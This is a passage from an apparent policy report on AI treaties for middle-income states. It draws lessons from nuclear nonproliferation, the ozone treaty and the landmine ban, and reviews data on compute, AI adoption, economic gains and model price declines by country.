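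New Paradigms Forum's *"Minimum Deterrence" and Nonproliferation* denies that other states accepted restraint in exchange for disarmament, and calls the belief in such a bargain very recent. Mexico's proposals suggest that some governments had a bargain in mind from the start, but Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only negotiation and sets no date. The treaty's initial 25-year term gave the non-nuclear members more leverage. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never taken effect because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. A government that accepts limits on AI in exchange for later benefits would be wise to keep its right to refuse a renewal.

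Article IV has produced modest sums. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund has roughly €100 million a year for some 150 countries and territories, or well under €1 million each. After countries had joined the treaty, suppliers also narrowed what they would sell. In 1974 India, which never signed, tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters then formed a group to control sales. They worried most about enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can make either reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. In 2004, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), President George W. Bush asked the exporters to stop selling this technology to any state that did not already have it. The exporters could not agree, so the Obama administration attached conditions to some of its agreements with individual countries. An AI treaty that promised "access" without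 saying to which models or how many chips would leave suppliers free to narrow what its poorer members could get.

### Two superpowers and a willing majority

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up secrecy and shared nuclear know-how with allies such as France and China, as the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) recounts. Soon afterwards they created the IAEA together to put safeguards on such help. Because the superpowers were competing for friends, other countries gained access to nuclear technology before any treaty offered it in exchange for restraint. American and Chinese companies now compete for AI customers in much the same way.

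*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the change of policy with a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states would rather go without the bomb if few others have one, so they comply willingly. A few would build one anyway, and only the superpowers can stop them. The superpowers have to act together, because if the United States alone punished a country, the Soviet Union could gain by befriending it. They can sustain this coercion only if there are few states to coerce. Coe and Vaynman find support for the model in data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

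Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to the trouble that France and China caused their patrons once they had their own nuclear weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017). He thinks the main causes were Moscow's worry about West Germany and the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States. If Coe and Vaynman are right, an ally that builds its own frontier AI model could push Washington and Beijing towards an agreement. Nuti's explanation would mean that the great powers will agree when they come to fear each other's systems, and that smaller states can do little to hurry them.

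The superpowers also offered different countries different terms. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* works out the superpowers' best mix of threats and bribes. Countries that lose little by complying join on the treaty's standard terms, those that lose more also get a side deal, and those that lose the most are punished. By this logic, Kenya or Peru could expect only the standard terms of an AI treaty, since neither would be giving up a frontier programme.

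India did much better by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the group's rule against nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. India thus kept its bombs and obtained much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that the treaty's Article IV offers. In the terms of Barrett's and Nordhaus's models, the exemption left India very little to gain by joining.

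### What the statistics can show

More than 190 countries have joined the NPT and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, and no country has managed to produce a weapon while under the treaty and its inspections. (Iraq, a member, did run a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War.)

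This record could look just as good if the treaty did nothing. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries never want a bomb, and all 80 sign. The other 20 want one, and five of them sign. If each of those 20 has a 50 percent chance of starting a weapons programme, whether or not it signs, then on average about 3 percent of members will start one, compared with 50 percent of non-members. The treaty would seem to have cut the risk by more than 90 percent, although it changed nobody's behaviour.

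CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies found less proliferation among treaty members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's 2016 study makes the most careful attempt to account for selection into the treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

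Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison still depends on what they could measure. A government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to look like one that doesn't, and dates for secret programmes are often guesses. But they calculate that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so the treaty probably did reduce proliferation. Members gain access to technology, accept inspections and risk punishment, and the estimate measures the combined effect of all three.

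Studies of access itself are less encouraging. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries which received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them, and that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann gives the example of Iran, which between 1988 and 1992 secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from fuel it had irradiated in a research reactor that the United States had supplied in the 1960s. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that technical aid from the IAEA was also associated with proliferation when it concerned the nuclear fuel cycle. Much of the agency's aid goes to other things, such as radiotherapy and pest control.

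The way suppliers choose recipients could make this danger look greater than it is. Fuhrmann's later work shows that suppliers favour allies, enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. A country with a dangerous enemy has a reason to want a bomb and is also more likely to get help, so some recipients might have started weapons programmes without help.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) tests a narrower claim, that building reactors to generate electricity makes proliferation more likely. Of the more than 15 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after the first power reactor opened in 1954, only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) already had an energy programme when they began. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to succeed if they tried. With so few cases,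 however, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

Miller argues that although reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, they also attract spies and inspectors and give a country more to lose from sanctions. According to a Belfer Center brief on his research, US intelligence was also less likely to underestimate a weapons programme that used civilian energy as cover. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing from a case study of Tito's Yugoslavia that civilian cooperation may often have hampered developing countries' capacity to build weapons.

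These results can be reconciled, because a cooperation agreement can give a country trained people and a small research reactor without much scrutiny, while a power programme ties it to foreign fuel, foreign engineers and regular inspections. If that is right, an AI coalition should worry less about how much access it gives than about whether the recipient still depends on the supplier afterwards. A subscription to a monitored cloud would preserve that dependence, as a power programme does, while a one-off shipment of chips would be more like a research reactor.

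### Access, pressure or protection

If technology did not bring about the restraint, sanctions may have. In 1976 American law began to make military and economic aid conditional on giving up nuclear weapons work. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) studies countries from 1950 to 2000 using a new record of US sanctions. It finds that sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but once the threat was credible, countries that depended on the United States for trade or security seldom started one. The countries that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed usually failed. Counting only those sanctions misses the cases in which the threat was enough.

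Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did afterwards, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. The timing fits the sanctions, but NPT membership was also growing, suppliers were restricting exports, and the Cold War ended in the middle of the second period. The decline was concentrated among countries that depended on the United States, which is better evidence for Miller's account.

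The effect of each tool is hard to isolate because Washington used them together. Bell (2023) lists alliances, troops and weapons, sanctions, and civilian nuclear cooperation as parts of one policy. In the early 1970s, for example, a still fairly poor South Korea sought a French reprocessing plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the supply of civilian reactors and the wider relationship, including the troops defending South Korea against the North. Seoul ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the plant in January 1976. Access to reactors was part of the pressure, but the troops must have mattered more.

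Ukraine received all three kinds of inducement but fared much worse. It inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow controlled their use. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in exchange for reactor fuel, financial help and written assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but the assurances didn't require anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

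On this evidence, access probably mattered most to the many countries that were inclined to comply anyway. It gave them something to show at home and made the treaty seem fairer. For the few that were seriously tempted not to comply, threats to withdraw protection or trade seem to have mattered more. On frontier AI, most middle-income states are in the first group, which suggests that a modest offer might be enough to get them to sign.

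Governments can struggle to deliver the benefits they promise in exchange for restraint. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF takes the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to break a commitment made by a predecessor from the other party. Miller (2019) recommends export credits and clearer rules on permitted business, so that companies return when a government lifts sanctions. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty if Washington promised chips but chip companies preferred other customers.

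### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest case of poorer countries getting paid for restraint. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The treaty took effect in 1989, once at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The United States and western Europe could nearly meet that threshold alone, so developing countries could not delay it.

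The Montreal Protocol combined a penalty for outsiders with easier terms for poorer members. From 1990 members could not import the chemicals it controlled from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Later bans on products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, mattered a great deal to an exporter like South Korea, which joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, but it followed the rules to keep its trade.

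Negotiators also considered a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 the members decided such a ban was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' ban on goods made with the help of uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each step by ten years. Later amendments added more chemicals and still allowed a delay.

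| Chemicals | Deadline for rich countries | Deadline for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Halons (fire extinguishers) | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide (pesticide) | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs (first replacements for CFCs) | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs (later replacements, cut by 80–85%) | 2036 | 2045 or 2047 |

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs, but both expected hundreds of millions of families to buy refrigerators. If their two billion or so people had each used 0.3 kilograms a year, the most the treaty would have allowed per person in a developing country, they would have consumed 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. The rich countries therefore could not protect the ozone layer for long without them. A ban on buying CFCs abroad was not much of a threat, because both countries could make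 their own.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The extra $80 million came to about four cents for each of their citizens, so the other terms were probably worth more. Developing countries got half the seats on the fund's committee, and no vote could pass without a majority of them. India also secured a clause recognising that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology.

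The fund's payments later grew. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out CFC production, and it released the money in instalments as inspectors confirmed each year's cut. It has approved more than $4 billion since 1991, and donors set its budget for 2024 to 2026 at $965 million. When members extended the treaty to HFCs in 2016, India bargained again and got a deadline of 2047, two years later than most developing countries and 11 years later than rich countries.

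Every country has now joined, so no one can compare members with outsiders as Fuhrmann and Lupu did. The case that money and delay brought in the large developing countries rests on the sequence of events: China and India stated their demands, the others met many of them, and both then joined. That sequence is persuasive, but the treaty also had unusually favourable conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion for $21 billion in costs. The benefits would still have exceeded $1.3 trillion even if no other country had cut CFCs. Neither government thinks it would gain from halting frontier AI alone.

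India and China had leverage because their future consumption could have undone everyone else's cuts. India's future data centres might similarly undo a cap on AI training, but its future use of AI would not. So an Indian negotiator would do better to point to India's planned computing capacity than to its number of users.

### Treaties without the great powers

In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. Talks under the UN convention on conventional weapons, where every decision needs consensus, had recently produced only partial restrictions. Canada and its partners negotiated outside that forum, and 122 states signed the new treaty in December 1997. It took effect in 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

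Some states outside the treaty changed their behavior. Legal trade in the mines almost disappeared, and China said in 2014 that its stockpile, once estimated at 110 million, had fallen below five million. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the ban existed, so the treaty cannot have caused that. In 2014 it also gave up using them outside the Korean Peninsula. It dropped this policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

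Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022. The war led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all rich countries that border Russia, to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The ban seems to have restrained non-members while they had little need for mines, but it did not restrain Russia, also a non-member, when it was fighting a major war.

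The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had less effect. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, and it took effect in 2021 after 50 ratifications. Its members include middle-income states such as Mexico, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Nigeria, but no NATO member and none of the nine nuclear-armed states. No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it, and China's arsenal has grown quickly since. But the United States was concerned enough to write to members in 2020 urging them to withdraw, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons.

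Governments discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement, for 13 years in the UN forum that Canada had left over landmines. On November 21, 2026, they agreed there to develop rules, as The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Either country can block a treaty in that forum. But in December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on such weapons and only three voted against, so supporters could take the subject elsewhere, as Canada did.

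They would then face the same choice as an AI coalition of middle powers. A treaty without the United States and Russia could be strict and quickly agreed, but it would bind few of the armies most likely to use the weapons. The landmine ban got some results without them because mines were cheap, old and of limited military value. Frontier AI has none of these features, so shame alone would probably do little to slow the companies or governments that build it.

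### How far the comparison with AI goes

The NPT restrains countries that lack nuclear weapons, while a high cap on AI training would at first restrain only the two countries that have frontier developers. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to a treaty with a low cap, or with strict rules on chips, than to one that binds only frontier companies.

Treaties differ in how easily violations can be detected. Nuclear inspectors have to account for very small amounts of material. The IAEA's key quantities are 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or eight kilograms of plutonium. But making such material takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can watch. CFCs are easier still to detect because they end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions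 soon fell again. A frontier data centre is also hard to hide, but satellites cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers, and air sampling cannot detect an illegal training run.

Poor detection would let cheats escape, and it may also lead other governments to prepare for an AI treaty's failure because they cannot tell whether it is working. Kaplow (2022) finds, in data from 1968 to 2010, that members of the nuclear nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations recently. States seem to comply partly because they believe that others do.

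Restraint is easier to accept when there is a substitute for what is given up. Factories could replace CFCs at moderate cost, and South Korea could rely on American troops instead of building a nuclear weapon. For a clinic or tax office, this year's frontier model is a fairly good substitute for next year's. The frontier states have no substitute for the strategic lead they hope to win. Most middle-income states would therefore give up less by accepting limits than the two countries whose restraint matters most.

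The ozone treaty's ten-year delay for poorer countries is probably the least suitable part to copy, because AI methods improve so quickly. At threefold a year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, better methods would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 59,000-fold in ten years. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take less than 2 × 10^21, or about three days on 16 of today's H100s. A poorer country with a ten-year exemption from a training cap could legally build what the AI treaty was meant to prevent. A delay would be much safer for duties that cost money but do little to contain the danger, such as incident reporting by hospitals and banks.

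*Private developers.* DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1988 that it would stop, and it expected to sell the replacements. An AI company could accept mandatory testing because it could still sell the models that passed, but a long pause would leave it with nothing new to sell. Private ownership also makes it harder for governments to keep promises of access. Under the ozone treaty, governments promised developing countries technology on fair terms, but companies held the patents. An Indian manufacturer seeking to make one of the new refrigerants was reportedly quoted $25 million, and developed its own process instead. Governments that promise poorer countries access to frontier models would have to buy that access from the developers or compel them to provide it.

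Nuclear suppliers could stop delivering fuel, but they could not take back what engineers had learned, just as nobody can take back published model weights. Stopping deliveries works only if other suppliers do the same. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the reactors it had built at Tarapur in India after a 1978 law required full inspections of its customers. France took over the contract in 1982, and the reactors kept running. An American threat to cut off AI would have the same weakness in any country that could switch to a Chinese model, unless China had also agreed to refuse that country access.

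## Measurements of compute, AI use and economic gain by country

A state that loses access to AI, or signs a treaty that freezes it, gives up benefits only in proportion to those it was getting. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure these benefits by counting chips and users and estimating economic gains. Their data vary widely in quality, but middle-income countries are clearly much further behind in chips than in users.

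### Where the chips are

Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show roughly where chips go next. Using such records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing. It was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

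That leaves about 18 percent of the computing power for all other countries, including rich ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents. If the shares since 2022 also apply to that total, the United States has one H100 equivalent for every 24 people, and the countries outside the United States and China have one for every 1,800. Europe, Japan and the Gulf hold many of the chips outside the United States and China, so most middle-income states must have even fewer per person than this ratio suggests.

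Smuggling makes estimates of compute by country less reliable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the chips that trade records place in Malaysia may therefore be in China.

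In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins classified countries by which chips customers could rent there. In October 2023 they listed the 187 "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres, of six large American and Chinese cloud companies. They placed a country in the Compute North if it hosted chips suited to training (Nvidia's A100 or H100), in the Compute South if it had only older chips better suited to running models, and among the Compute Deserts if it had neither. The table sorts their data by countries' income groups at the time and splits the deserts into two groups.

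| Public cloud in October 2023 | Middle-income countries | Some rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chips suited to training | China, India | United States, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Older AI chips only | Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand, Turkey | Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Cloud region without AI chips | Philippines | Finland, Norway, United Arab Emirates |
| No cloud region | Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Vietnam and most others | Austria, Denmark, New Zealand |

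Apart from China, India was the only middle-income country in the top row, and just one of its nine cloud regions had the better chips. Denmark and New Zealand were in the bottom row, but neither lacks AI, because a country with good connections and friendly suppliers can do without its own chips.

The team repeated the census in 2025 and added three European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips for training models, and nine had chips only for running them. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips, and South Africa the only African one. Argentina, Chile and Peru had each appeared in the 2023 data with one region of older chips, so either the cloud companies withdrew those chips or the researchers stopped counting them.

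A census of cloud regions is a poor measure of a country's computing power because cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. In 2023 China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, although the United States had far more computing power. The census also leaves out private clusters, smaller local firms and government schemes such as India's subsidised national pool, which had about 38,000 chips in early 2026. That pool is important to Indian universities but holds only roughly 0.2 percent of the world's AI chips.

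### Who owns the chips and who makes them

A government has the most direct authority over a data centre on its own territory, but governments also have authority over the companies that own the data centre and make its chips. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore separate three questions: how much compute is in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips.

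Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. American companies run 87 of the AI regions in the 2025 census, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of those 87 are abroad. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

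The makers of the chips are even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford data, attributes more than 95 percent of the chips to American companies. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. A country such as Indonesia can switch to a Chinese model in weeks, but it will probably have to run that model on American chips for some years.

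A bank in São Paulo might use a data centre under Brazilian jurisdiction whose owner and chipmaker are both American. Brazil could tax the data centre, inspect it or close it. The US government could order the owner to stop serving the bank and could stop the next shipment of chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same separation between location and company nationality across the wider industry. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but find only one of those activities on Swiss soil. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves government control.

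Governments with cheap electricity often hope to attract data centres and export computing as a service. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, tests whether this would work, using a trade model of 85 countries for the World Bank. Chips make up most of the cost of computing and sell at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. If electricity is a tenth of the cost, a country that halves its electricity price saves 5 percent, and slightly higher interest rates or a customer's doubts about its data laws can cancel out that saving. In Lokshin's model, several developing countries can produce compute cheaply, but few can sell it abroad competitively, mainly because buyers and lenders do not trust their institutions enough.

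### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1 percent, and the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent. IT-Online reports that South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, ranked 46th of 147 with 23.1 percent, about three-quarters of the US share.

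Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) puts AI use at 24.7 percent in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South, and describes the divide as widening. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points during 2025, but use in the North was about 1.75 times use in the South in both halves of the year, so the South grew at about the same rate from a lower starting level. The South is not an income group, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular middle-income state.

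Microsoft's method for estimating AI use is weakest in the countries that matter most here. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for how many people have computers and how many use phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). The estimates depend more on these adjustments in Nigeria than in Norway. Where Microsoft has too little data, it assigns a country the average for its region, so several African countries have identical figures (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). Coverage is also poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

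Microsoft counts people, so a student who asks one question counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much people use its Claude models, and it shows a much larger gap between countries. Its September 2025 edition divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. The United States scored 3.62, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age American therefore used Claude about 13 times as much as the average working-age Indian. Across countries, 1 percent more income per person was associated with about 0.7 percent more use.

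Claude is popular with programmers and businesses, costs more than many rivals and is not sold in China, so the index probably exaggerates the gap for AI in general. It may describe paid, work-related use fairly well. Many people in middle-income countries have tried AI, but far fewer have built it into their work. A firm that has done so loses more if its access is cut off.

With household surveys, researchers don't have to infer AI use from one company's data. Brazil's official internet survey for 2025 found that 32 percent of internet users aged ten or older, or about 50 million people, had used generative AI. The share was 69 percent in the richest class and 16 percent in the two poorest. Eurostat found that 32.7 percent of everyone aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used it that year. The Brazilian figure leaves out people who are not online, so Brazil is somewhat further behind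 than the two percentages suggest. It is still close for a country with around a quarter of Europe's income per person.

Poorer countries have less to lose for now because fewer of their people use AI. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that about 5 percent of people use AI in many low-income countries, against two-thirds or more in high-income ones. The high-income figure is far above Microsoft's 24.7 percent for the Global North, which shows how much these estimates depend on what a survey counts as use. Search engines and phones now include AI that many people use without choosing to.

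Even allowing for these errors, the gap in users is much smaller than the gap in chips. On the rough figures above, the United States has about 75 times as many H100s per person as the countries outside the two frontier states. The gap in users can be smaller because people in Brazil or South Africa can use chips in Virginia.

### What economists expect countries to gain

Forecasts of the economic gain from AI usually start with the share of work it could affect. Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in *Gen-AI* (2024) that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. The share is higher in richer countries because they have more office work and fewer farm labourers.

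In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used the share of work exposed to AI to estimate the gain in productivity. He estimated that firms in the United States would profitably hand 4.6 percent of tasks to AI within ten years, and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of 14.4 percent to get a gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. A middle-income country with two-thirds as much exposed work would gain about 0.4 percent, all else equal.

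Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with the tools of 2022 and 2023. AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so both of his factors are probably much too low. The comparison between countries may be more reliable than the totals. Firms in poorer countries also save less when AI replaces an hour of work, since wages are lower and the model costs about the same.

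The IMF's fullest comparison is *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), by Cerutti and colleagues. They use a multi-industry model of the world economy that accounts for how exposed each country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Ereli notes that low-income countries average less than half the score of high-income ones on the preparedness measure, which combines infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Growth from AI could be more than twice as high in advanced economies as in low-income countries, with emerging markets in between. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

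Access is only one of the three factors, so a treaty that offered only access would do little for a country held back by the other two. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), a study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, covers Latin America, where most people live in middle-income countries. It uses household surveys to find jobs in which generative AI could make workers more productive. Nearly half of the people in those jobs lacked the digital access they would need at work.

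UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives a much larger number in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, which forecasts that the world market for AI will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. These figures are for sales, and Peru could buy a lot of AI without earning anything from that market. Peru's gain would be the difference between what AI is worth to its firms and citizens and what they pay for it. No one has measured this gain well for any middle-income country.

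### Benefits that trials have measured

Randomised trials cover much less than these models but depend on fewer assumptions. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a trial in which teachers led pupils in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini model for eight weeks. The pupils' mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress there and would move an average pupil past about 10 percent of the class. Stronger pupils gained most. Google was testing its own product, and Sierra Leone is a low-income country, so the result may not hold in schools in Brazil or Thailand.

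*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial that found something similar in Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country. The trial offered secondary-school pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons with a Microsoft assistant that ran on GPT-4. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations. The comparison group did not get the extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more time and attention rather than from the model.

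Results for small businesses are less encouraging. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp, which on average did not affect their business performance. Those who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, but those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems that generic advice did little to solve.

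These trials suggest that a freeze would take away less than the forecasts imply. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and anyone can now download better models for free. Nigeria could extend the programme to every school in the country without any model a treaty might forbid. The obstacles are shortages of devices, electricity and teachers' time, which a rich coalition could pay to fix. But researchers can only run trials on AI that already exists. If later models could diagnose patients without a doctor or design a drug for a neglected disease, they could be worth far more to Nigeria than the gains measured in school trials.

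### How much American companies need foreign customers

Middle-income countries are important customers by number of users. Yan Liu and He Wang of the World Bank found in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024) that middle-income economies produced more than half of all visits to the leading generative AI websites, and low-income economies less than 1 percent. In Anthropic's index for September 2025, the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude use and India for 7.2 percent, the second-largest share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, or roughly one in nine of its users worldwide.

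India has 11 percent of OpenAI's users but brings in a much smaller share of its revenue. OpenAI sells a basic subscription there for 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and in late 2025 it began giving new subscribers a year for free. If 5 percent of its Indian users paid the full price, it would earn about $270 million a year from them, or around 2 percent of its roughly $13 billion in revenue for 2025. The 5 percent figure is a guess, and business customers would add to the total, but revenue from India would have to be several times higher to match the country's share of users.

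Older technology companies publish their sales by region, which gives a rough upper limit on the share from middle-income countries. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned 49 percent of its 2024 revenue in the United States, 29 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 16 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and 6 percent in the rest of the Americas. The last three groups include high-income countries such as Japan, Australia, Canada and those of western Europe, so the middle-income share is well below half, and probably below a fifth. Most of this revenue comes from advertising, so the share for AI services could be different.

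If India or Brazil carried out a threat to close its market, an American AI company would therefore lose many users but little of its current income. The company might care more about the future, especially if it expected those users to become richer or a Chinese rival to win them.

The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. A contract of a given size is therefore about ten times as large a share of the Chinese group's revenue. Indonesia or Brazil may be able to get better terms from Alibaba than from OpenAI, and Beijing may have more commercial reason than Washington to keep such countries from feeling excluded by a treaty.

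### How long a cheaper model takes to arrive

A country that cannot afford today's best AI can wait until it becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, it fell much faster. A model that scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another model reached that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop equivalent to at least 80-fold a year.

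If prices fall by a factor r each year, a buyer who can pay only 1/k of today's price must wait log k / log r years. The last two rows of the table use slower rates of price decline, like those a limit on AI might cause.

| Yearly fall in price | Wait until the price is a tenth | Wait until it is a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 80-fold | 6 months | 13 months |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 40 months |
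| 2-fold | 40 months | 80 months |

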